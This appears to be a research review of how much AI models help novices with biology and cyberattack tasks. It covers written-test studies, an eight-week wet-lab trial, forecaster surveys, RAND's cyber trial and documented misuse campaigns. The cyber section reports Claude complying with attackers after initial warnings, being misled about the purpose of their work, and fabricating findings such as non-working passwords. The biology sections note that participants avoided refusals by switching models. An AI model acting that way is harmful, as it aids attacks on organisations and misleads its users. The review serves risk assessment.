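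Every 30 minutes, participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

### How large the benefit was

The study's main result, 4.16 (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, or to about three and a half times the baseline. With a 5% baseline, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of between 12% and 27% with AI. If the novices had started at 50% accuracy, the same odds ratio would have taken them to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

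Gupta and colleagues mistakenly list the 4.16 as an accuracy gain in their table of uplift studies. The error matters less than it might because raw scores on some tests rose by even more. On VCT, accuracy rose more than fivefold, from 5.1% to 27.7%.

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with help from AI, objects that 17% is still a low level of competence. The score is low in absolute terms, but even expert virologists averaged only 22% on VCT.

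The largest gap was in one of the three coding tasks, where the average score was 78% with AI and 17% without. Fifteen people did each coding task, and those averages would fit seven successes among nine people with AI and one among six without. In another coding task, everyone in both groups scored zero.

### Novices, experts and models working alone

The next table compares the groups on five of the tests. Where the paper gives no exact score for novices without AI, the table shows an upper limit, because AI users did better on every test except Long-Form Virology. Dashes mark scores the paper doesn't state.

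| Test | Novices with AI | Novices without AI | Experts without AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 27.7% | 5.1% | 22.2% | – |
| HPCT | 41.3% | 10.4% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| MBCT | 25.3% | Below 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Below 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Below 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time, although extra time did little for novices without AI.

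On most tests, the best model, answering from a single prompt, outscored people who had spent up to 90 minutes working with several models. The gap was 24 percentage points on MBCT and 18 on LAB-Bench. The paper doesn't give a score for models working alone on VCT, but o3, which participants could use, had already scored 43.8% on the full test. On HPCT, participants tied with the average model, so the best model almost certainly beat them.

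The single-shot scores overstated what these users achieved with the models, even though they had time to ask follow-up questions. The result supports using a model's score as a rough ceiling for beginners, at least on written questions where they aren't told whether their answers are right.

Humanity's Last Exam is the main exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, ahead of the best model, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is weak. Five correct answers out of 18 would give a score of 27.8%, and a model that gets 21.1% of questions right would get at least five out of 18 about one time in three. The researchers also stopped this test early because some participants recognised questions that had been posted online in full. A participant who had seen a posted answer could have beaten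 the model without being helped by collaboration.

A few LAB-Bench questions were online too. The researchers kept the test and asked participants not to look at the answers. They couldn't enforce this, but participants had little reason to cheat because their pay didn't depend on their scores. The lack of a reward for high scores may also have made people give up sooner, especially those without AI.

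### The longest task

AI made no clear difference on Long-Form Virology, the only task that lasted longer than six hours. Novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Novices with AI did significantly better on the fourth of the six parts, but those without it did better on the second, third and fifth.

Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they gave every participant the key scientific paper and up to two hours to study it. A model could have helped participants find the right source, but the control group already had it. One participant without AI wrote that a model seemed less necessary here than on tasks that involved more searching. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by running the task without the paper. If it is right, AI's advantage on the other tests may come in large part from faster searching, and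 someone who already has good sources would gain less from AI.

The researchers also left a required section out of the instructions for the sixth part, which affected three of its ten marking criteria, so they scored participants on the other seven. Both groups had the same instructions, so the omission doesn't explain why AI failed to help, but it does make the comparison with standalone models unreliable. Refusals also make that comparison unreliable, because two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts and scored zero for each refusal.

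*Novice Uplift?* suggests that its generous time limit, up to 13 hours, explains why it found so much more benefit than earlier trials. The results don't fit this explanation well, because the 13-hour task is the one with no gain and the large gains on VCT and HPCT came within an hour and a half. Better models seem a more likely explanation, since the earliest trials used models from 2023.

### How scores changed over the hours

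The AI group's scores rose over time on most tests, including HPCT, World Class Biology and the coding task with the largest gap, while the scores of people without AI barely changed. On Long-Form Virology, the AI group's scores fell slightly. According to Scale AI's summary of the study, the advantage from AI often grew as people spent longer on a task.

Part of the benefit came early, since on the three tests where people had to select every correct statement, AI users' answers were closer to the answer key from the first checkpoint onward. Four of the eight tests had a 90-minute limit, which allowed at most three half-hourly checkpoints, so their curves have very few points. Because people stopped once they were no longer making progress, averaging only those still working would make extra time look more useful than it was.

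The flat scores without AI are consistent with the retry model. Extra attempts help only people who can tell that an attempt has failed, and nobody in this study found out whether an answer was right. The internet group could read for another hour and still have no reason to drop a wrong answer. AI users at least had answers from AI models that might contradict their own or each other.

Some laboratory failures are obvious to anyone, so people without AI would probably also improve over the weeks. That could narrow the advantage of people with AI.

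### Relying on the models and checking them

Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to label participants' notes. Of the notes from people with AI, 94% showed them using it for research, 83% trying to verify its output, 81% asking it directly for an answer, and 52% unsure which model to believe. The researchers describe these figures as shares of participants, but the percentages are consistent with a total of 77 records, so they probably counted some people more than once.

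The paper found that people who trusted the models more tended to score higher. This could help explain why people did worse than the models alone. On the tests where every statement in an answer must be right, a novice who wrongly overrules the model on one statement gets no credit for that answer. Novices who compare several models also often have little basis for choosing between them when they disagree. Some people may have used a weaker model.

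Trusting the model helps on questions where it is usually better than the user. It isn't a good rule for practical work, because in a laboratory the model depends on the user's description, and a user who accepts every suggestion won't notice when that description was wrong.

**Correcting mistakes.** The researchers estimate that AI raised the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, and they suggest that this may explain more of the improvement in scores than explanations or searching do. If so, AI would be raising *d*, the chance of noticing a failure, as well as *p*. But the confidence interval runs from 6 to 67 points. The raw shares of records with at least one such correction were much closer, at 17% with AI and 10% without, though the researchers warn against using these to compare the groups. The labels may also be unreliable, because 22%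 of the records from people without AI are labeled as including an "LLM refusal", unless that label means something other than it appears to.

Participants themselves named spotting errors as the most useful kind of help after only 12% of tasks. They named explanations of concepts after 35% and finding information after 25%.

The confidence ratings are less encouraging about *d*. People with AI were more confident at every checkpoint, and many ended up almost certain. When they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without AI. Their confidence was therefore a somewhat better guide, but it was still wrong more often than right. Someone who is certain of a wrong answer has no reason to try again until a real-world result contradicts it.

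**Safeguards.** In about 90% of the records, participants mentioned no trouble getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly limit misuse in realistic conditions, but they infer this from what participants left out of their notes. *Novice Uplift?* argues that most of the questions were too harmless to trigger a refusal. That can't be the whole explanation, because SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions on HPCT and MBCT. Participants could avoid such refusals by switching to another model, and few used Opus 4. The study can't show how easily people would get the same help from today's models.

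### From the screen to weeks of practical work

The study is strong evidence that AI helped beginners answer hard biology questions in 2025. It is weaker evidence about long collaborations than its 13-hour limit suggests, since most of the written questions took at most 90 minutes and extra time gave participants no new results to discuss with the AI. In terms of the retry model, the study measures how much AI improves an attempt made without real-world feedback.

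The gap between people and models may also have changed since. SecureBio's dashboard of biology tests shows model scores still rising, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models handle poor prompts much better. Both changes should help beginners, but the gap could still grow if standalone scores rise faster than people's ability to use the models.

A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, on-screen tasks and laboratory work. It recommends measuring several abilities separately, including finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. Zhang's tests cover the first three, with troubleshooting tested through questions about somebody else's experiment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn such evidence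 into a numerical danger threshold. It proposes one for cyberattacks but finds the evidence on biology too limited.

On-screen results would matter more if the beginner didn't have to do the physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes a novice who designs a protocol with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of hands-on skill would then matter much less, though the design would still have to be right. The task closest to this kind of design work in Zhang's study is Long-Form Virology, where people who had the key paper did just as well without AI.

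## Laboratory trials lasting days and weeks

In a laboratory trial, participants do the physical work themselves, so a mistake in the plan or at the bench results in a failed sample. They can describe the failure to an AI model and try again, so these trials come closest to testing extended human-AI collaboration in biology. Few such trials exist, and those published before 2026 were short or had ten participants or fewer. The eight-week trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit, is by far the largest.

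### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so many knew some biology despite their limited laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI.

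The AI group could switch freely between leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended.

Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in total. They had five harmless tasks:

- micropipetting, which means measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately
- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive and growing
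- molecular cloning, or assembling pieces of DNA into a specified design
- virus production, using a virus that doesn't cause disease and can't reproduce by itself
- RNA quantification, or measuring how much of a genetic molecule a sample contains

The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production, which stand in for the laboratory work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants the goal of each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

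The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to use the product of one task in the next, but harder in others, because they couldn't study between sessions, email anyone or post questions on a forum.

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded without AI | Ratio | Reached milestone with AI | Reached milestone without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
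| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | – | – |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 75% | 64% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 29% | 24% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 13% | 13% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 18% | 9% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | – | – |

Four people with AI and five without succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main outcome (*P* = 0.759). The *P* value is above 0.5 because the test was only for a benefit from AI, and the group without AI did slightly better.

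A result based on nine people can still rule out some effects. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. Righetti's danger threshold was a rise of 10 points, though it concerned science graduates and real hazardous work. A rise that large looks unlikely for these beginners, with these models, over eight weeks.

AI seems to have helped most clearly with cell culture, though the difference in success rates was just short of significance (*P* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session or finished early, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without (*P* = 0.025). That test was also one-sided, designed to detect only a benefit, and a two-sided test would give *P* of about 0.05. The researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks, and limiting the comparison to these people can unbalance the randomized groups.

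AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average (interval: one to eleven days), counting only time within the trial. Those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. This fits the retry model, in which AI mainly saves time when people can make many attempts and recognise their failures.

Few people succeeded at the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the evidence from all five tasks. Their statistical model allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between participants. They assumed that AI's effects on the different tasks are related, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on results from the others. They then used the model to predict AI's effect on a new task of the same general kind.

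They estimated that AI would make success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35).

These are probably the best single summaries of the trial, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The analysis also includes micropipetting and RNA quantification, which aren't core tasks. A small benefit is more likely than none, and a tripling of success is unlikely.

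### More progress without more finishers

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps, from starting each task to completing it. For every step except the last one in molecular cloning, the share of participants who reached it was larger in the AI group. Active Site's summary gives the count as 16 of 17 steps rather than 21 of 22, but describes the same pattern and exception.

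The 22 comparisons are linked. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so one early lead can carry through a whole task, and the same people attempted all four tasks. When the researchers analysed each task separately and allowed for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%. This is reasonable evidence of a benefit, but much weaker than winning 21 of 22 independent comparisons, which would almost never happen by chance.

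The choice of steps also affects the comparison. Before the trial, the researchers set one milestone for each task, and in virus production the AI group did very slightly worse on it. The list of 22 steps uses an easier standard at the same point in the task, and the AI group did better on that standard. The original milestone was a poor measure of partial progress, because 14 AI users completed virus production but only 10 reached the milestone. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, the researchers had lowered the standard for completing the task.

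Chance is the simplest of several possible explanations for how AI could have helped people progress without producing more finishers. Four people finished in the AI group and five in the other, so two more successful AI users would have reversed the result. Many more people reached the early steps, so a modest benefit is easier to detect there.

The final count included only participants who passed all three core tasks. AI users did better than the internet group at cell culture and virus production, but 12 of them completed cloning, compared with 14 in the internet group. Of the 14 AI users who produced the virus, at most 4 had also completed cloning. Help with the other tasks adds little to the final count while so few participants complete cloning.

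Some of the apparent benefit of AI in virus production may come from its users' greater success at cell culture, which participants had to complete before attempting the virus. Among those who passed cell culture, 26% of the AI group and 21% of the internet group produced the virus, a ratio of about 1.2, compared with 1.5 among all participants. This comparison is uncertain because those who passed with AI may have been less able, on average, than those who passed without it.

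More time might have let the AI group finish their projects, but only if they were still making progress. Many who got stuck on cloning were working from a wrong design.

### Wrong advice about cloning

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI helped more with cell culture than with cloning, the opposite of what they had assumed when planning it. They had expected AI to raise the success rate from 58.5% to 85.5% in cloning, but only from 53% to 58% in cell culture. That assumption seems natural, since much of cloning is planning done on a computer, while cell culture depends on manual skill and a trained eye. But participants got useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, while for cloning the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the right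 ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, later used the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out where cloning had failed. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having requested the correct pieces of DNA, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those in the laboratory. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, so the original count made it look as if most had failed at the laboratory work.

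In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 AI users who requested materials used a wrong combination of pieces, and another 4 used an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% on the original count. Hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle, but roughly half of the 60 were following a plan that couldn't succeed however well they carried it out.

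The reanalysis shows that poor advice held people back, but it doesn't show that AI left them worse off than websites would have. These counts cover only the AI group, and the internet group did about as well at cloning without AI advice. The 41% figure is probably too high for beginners in general, because people who got the plan right may also have been better at laboratory work.

Some on-screen tests had already found this weakness. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models could find the DNA sequences for a design but had trouble assembling the whole design. For example, they joined parts in the wrong order. But on the institute's troubleshooting questions, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts. A developer who looked only at troubleshooting scores would have expected models to help people with cloning much more than they did, and a short test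 of the specific task would have been a better guide.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. If so, the trial's results for cloning probably underestimate what a beginner could do with a current model, while its results for hands-on work may be less out of date.

### Falling faith in the models

Hong and colleagues surveyed participants in weeks 2 and 8. Over that time, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the researchers conclude that the AI users were reacting to the models' limitations and not just to the difficulty of the tasks.

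That seems likely, given how often the models were wrong about cloning. But the timing may also have contributed. In week 2, many people were still doing basic work, for which the models gave good instructions. By week 8, those still trying had reached problems that the models handled badly. The internet group was stuck on the same problems and could only guess how a model would have handled them.

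The laboratory participants became less impressed with AI, although it had probably helped them a little. Their opinions would have been a poor measure of uplift, as users' opinions were in METR's first trial with software developers.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because people used models from three companies, which split the votes for AI. They also used AI models more often than any single website. Still, video has an advantage for manual skills, because it shows beginners how an experienced person holds a tool or what healthy cells look like, even if they don't know what to ask.

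Participants in the AI group could also upload photographs of their work to the models, but 40% never did. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on photographs and questions like those a beginner might send, and it first saw a model outperform experts on these tests in mid-2025, about when the trial began. Participants who didn't upload photographs may therefore have missed useful help.

### What forecasters expected

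Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows the median forecasts of the share of each trial group that would complete all three core tasks.

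| Forecasters | With AI | Without AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27% | 12% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

Most forecasters overestimated both the beginners and the models. The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because people who do this work daily forget how hard it is to learn. Yet their two median forecasts imply the smallest relative benefit from AI, a ratio of 1.3, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate. They seem to have misjudged how hard the tasks were more than how much the models would help. With only 17 virologists, this could also be noise.

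Parry's team also asked the forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median forecast was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and 9 raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

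A small revision makes sense. The trial made a large benefit from mid-2025 models less likely, but the question was about 2028, when people will have better models. An attacker also needs more than skill. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk roughly doubled, to 0.7%.

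After seeing the results, forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The 2026 figure is barely higher than the internet group's rate in 2025, and it looks low given the later cloning reanalysis.

By a rough calculation, correcting one kind of mistake, choosing the wrong pieces, could have raised the AI group's completion rate to the level forecasters expected for 2030. Of the 60 AI users who requested materials, 29 had workable plans, and 12 of those (41%) completed cloning. If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed cloning. If a third of those had also passed the other core tasks, as happened in the trial, about 11% of the AI group would have finished, matching the 2030 forecast. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because the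 people who chose the wrong pieces may also have been less skilled at the bench.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller study with a task that took about three days. The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, and each person could try twice.

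On the first attempt, three of the five AI users got through all three days, compared with one of the five people without AI. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour would appear about one time in four.

The gap narrows further in the final laboratory test. The researchers defined success as finding the protein in the finished sample, and three AI users and two others succeeded. Another person in each group completed all the steps but had no detectable protein.

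The gap shrank on the second attempt, as the retry model predicts, but ten participants are too few to confirm it. A more basic problem is that an expert stepped in whenever participants got stuck, sometimes helping them write a better prompt. Both groups therefore had some access to a human mentor, which would tend to hide any benefit from AI.

The observations are more informative than the counts. In early tests, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could watch and talk, expecting beginners to prefer it to text. People found it distracting and went back to text. It also kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid that mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

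Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should describe how AI changes what people do rather than try to establish statistical significance. That is sensible for a study of ten people, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know the size of the effect, which description alone can't provide.

### Did people who used the models more do better?

The UK AI Security Institute has also run laboratory studies. It reports that novices can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks when they have an AI model, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute gives no sample size and doesn't say how people without a model did, so these results aren't evidence of uplift.

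Hong and colleagues found no clear relation between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded. They could test this only in cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the other tasks. They measured use by the average number of tokens per session. Total use over the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. People who used the models one standard deviation more than average had 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval of 0.71 to 2.73. The number of images people uploaded made no apparent difference either, with an odds ratio of 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52).

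The data are compatible with a substantial benefit from heavier use of the models, no benefit, or some harm, so the authors go too far in writing that participants who used the models more "did not perform better". About 69% of AI users succeeded at cell culture. Starting from that rate, an odds ratio of 1.39 would mean 75% success for a heavier user, with an interval from 61% to 86%.

The two findings may therefore not conflict. The studies also measured different things. The institute counted interactions during hard tasks, while Active Site counted tokens in a task that most of the internet group managed without AI. Heavier use presumably matters more where people can't succeed without help. A token count is also a crude measure, since one good question can help more than a long pasted document.

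Even a clear correlation between use and success wouldn't show that using a model more causes success. The researchers randomly assigned access to AI, but participants decided how much to use it. Persistent people may ask more questions and practise more carefully, so they would succeed more often even if the answers were useless. Success can also lead to more use, because someone who gets further into a task has more to ask about.

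Other influences on success can hide a model's real benefit. Suppose half the participants find a task easy, rarely ask the model for help and succeed 80% of the time. The other half find it hard and ask constantly, which raises their success rate from 20% to 40%. The model doubled the heavy users' chances, but they still succeed half as often as the light users.

Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly varying how much help people get, for example by limiting some participants' daily messages. Until someone does this, the comparison between the two randomly assigned groups is much better evidence about cause than any comparison among AI users.

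### Novices or experts?

Some critics think the trial should have tested experts rather than beginners. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they are likely to benefit from a better model before beginners do. If companies wait until beginners succeed in a trial, the model may already have been helping more capable people for some time. Past attackers often had training. The Aum Shinrikyo cult's biological programme included people with graduate degrees, and a senior biodefence researcher was probably behind the 2001 letter attacks in the United States.

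One reply is that there are far more beginners than experts. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 with doctorates in biology. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a beginner for the two groups to pose the same danger. AI also helps some experts less, because they already know how to do the work.

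The calculation assumes that experts and beginners are equally likely to want to cause harm and to act on it. It also doesn't address the point about timing. Experts could become more dangerous years earlier than beginners, and a large number of beginners who can't finish the work poses little danger.

Another reason to study beginners is that they may not stay beginners for long. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak distinguish basic laboratory skills from expert judgement. They estimate that people can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to recognise common failures in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They believe the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills.

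The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned cell culture in eight weeks without a teacher or AI, although researchers had expected the task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But fewer than one in five people in either group completed cloning or virus production. People may acquire basic skills quickly, but almost no one managed to combine several techniques without a mentor in the time available.

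Both kinds of trial seem necessary because they answer different questions. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for instance, concerns people with basic technical training, while CB-2 concerns expert teams. The biggest gap may be people in between, such as someone with a biology degree and a year of laboratory work who is stuck on one technique. Such a person might have noticed that a model's cloning design was wrong and asked again. Hong's trial had too few experienced participants to show how much difference experience makes. Prior biology experience didn't predict success in cell culture, but 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience.

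As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published laboratory trials that use 2026 models or that measure uplift among people with laboratory experience. Cost is one likely reason. METR reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, though it argues that this is affordable because a leading biology benchmark can cost more. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial and that the method could extend to people with more training, such as PhD students.

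## Cyberattacks: a controlled trial and records of real campaigns

Biology researchers can only guess how their trials compare with real attempts. In computer security, however, RAND has run a randomised trial with human participants, and AI developers have described people who spent weeks or months using the developers' models to attack real organisations. The two kinds of evidence seem to disagree, because people in the trial got little measurable help from AI, while some real attackers used it to break into a dozen or more organisations.

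### RAND's trial

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps people who aren't expert hackers to carry out cyberattacks. RAND's 2024 biology study had found no clear benefit from AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND randomly gave half of them access to AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

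Participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. They worked on three attack chains, each a series of linked steps against a practice system. One chain covered network operations, another covered exploiting an operating system, and the third covered finding and exploiting software flaws. According to a follow-up paper, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots.

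Most of the effects on completing a chain were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so we can learn little about uplift from those chains.

On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. RAND calls this limited evidence that novices gain more. If half of the participants were novices and all of them tried this chain, each group in the trial had about 39 novices, and the margin of error on the 18 points would be about 15 to 22 points either way. The margin on the 13-point difference between novices and technical participants would be wider.

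Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was significant. These figures exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, they were probably slow, and including their times would understate how much AI sped people up.

### Getting started and carrying through

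AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would be a benefit across all the tasks in a chain.

How many people finish an attack depends a lot on whether AI helps only with the first step (onboarding) or with every step (execution). Suppose an attack has five steps and a beginner has a 50% chance of passing each one, so about 3% finish. If AI raises the chance at only the first step to 90%, about 6% finish. If it raises the chance at every step to 70%, about 17% finish. A researcher who looked only at the first step would see a gain of 40 percentage points from the onboarding help and only 20 from the execution help.

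RAND's trial can't rule out that AI helps people execute an attack, because so few participants got far enough to need that help. Similarly, in the eight-week laboratory trial, AI users reached more of the early steps but did not finish all the steps more often.

It's unclear how weeks of work would change onboarding uplift. In that time, people without AI could learn the basics from courses and videos, so the gap should shrink among those who keep going. A determined attacker also needs less encouragement than a trial participant. But some people would never start without AI, and they are missing from trials, where everyone has already agreed to try. RAND advises developers to focus on not enabling new would-be attackers, which makes sense if onboarding is the main effect.

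Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request at least once, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of all AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore tested the models with at least some of their safeguards in place, unlike the eight-week laboratory trial.

A few extra messages take up a much larger share of an eight-hour session than of a campaign lasting months. But long use also gives a developer more chances to notice what someone is doing. In one espionage campaign, attackers misled Claude about the purpose of their work, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. A short trial measures the delay from refusals but not the risk of a ban.

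### Campaigns lasting months

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of real attacks. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand payment, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions, but Claude still made many of the decisions, including which data to take.

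The table lists three campaigns whose length is known. The first comes from the same report. The second comes from news coverage of research by Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity company, and the third from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

| Targets | Length | Who | What AI did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese telecoms, government and farming systems | Nine months | A skilled Chinese-speaking actor | Advised, wrote code and analysed findings | Expertise and day-to-day control |
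| Nine Mexican government agencies | About two and a half months | One person or a small group | Ran most of the remote commands | Goals and instructions, in 1,088 prompts |
| European political parties, media and think tanks | One month | One French-speaking activist | Scouted targets, reviewed code and helped build tools | Targets and overall direction |

The Vietnamese campaign most closely resembles the kind of extended collaboration a laboratory trial would test. The attacker knew several kinds of computer system well and consulted Claude on activities in 12 of the 14 categories security analysts use to classify what attackers do. Anthropic believes the attacker got into major telecoms providers and government databases.

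In Mexico, the agent did more of the work itself. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that the 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, and that Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands. On average, the person started a session roughly every two days and sent about 32 prompts in each, and each prompt led to about five commands.

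Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied, according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic then investigated and banned the accounts.

Reports disagree on basic facts of this case. Hackread describes a single hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) gives January, not February, as the end of the theft. The number of hackers matters because enabling one person to do a team's work is a much larger uplift than helping a team work faster.

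The activist in the third case tracked 42 organisations and got into at least 14. Anthropic found that this person also built a searchable site of stolen personal data, aimed at people linked to a political movement. The activist used stolen access to Claude, so banning their own account couldn't have stopped the campaign. Parts of the campaign ran for hours or days with little human input.

### How the attackers divided the work

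Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows most clearly what the humans still did. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to target about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

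People chose the targets, when to move from scouting to attacking, and what to steal. They also had to check Claude's claims, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work.

That is the retry model's *d*, the chance of noticing a failure, and it tends to be high in computer attacks. An attacker who tries a password finds out in seconds whether it works, while a failed cell culture may take days to notice and longer to explain. The same false claim from an AI model therefore sets back an attacker much less than it sets back a beginner in a lab.

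Some attackers also worked around the models' poor memory over long projects. The espionage group's system kept context across sessions lasting several days. Another Chinese-speaking group, described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, saved its target lists, progress and standing instructions so that each session could start where the last one stopped. This automates what Laban and colleagues advise ordinary users to do by hand.

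### What OpenAI reports, and what typical misuse looks like

OpenAI's accounts are less dramatic. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that attackers were adding AI to methods they already used, mostly to work faster, and were not gaining new kinds of ability. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are about scams and covert influence operations, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two more influence operations. Neither 2026 report includes a case of someone breaking into networks over weeks.

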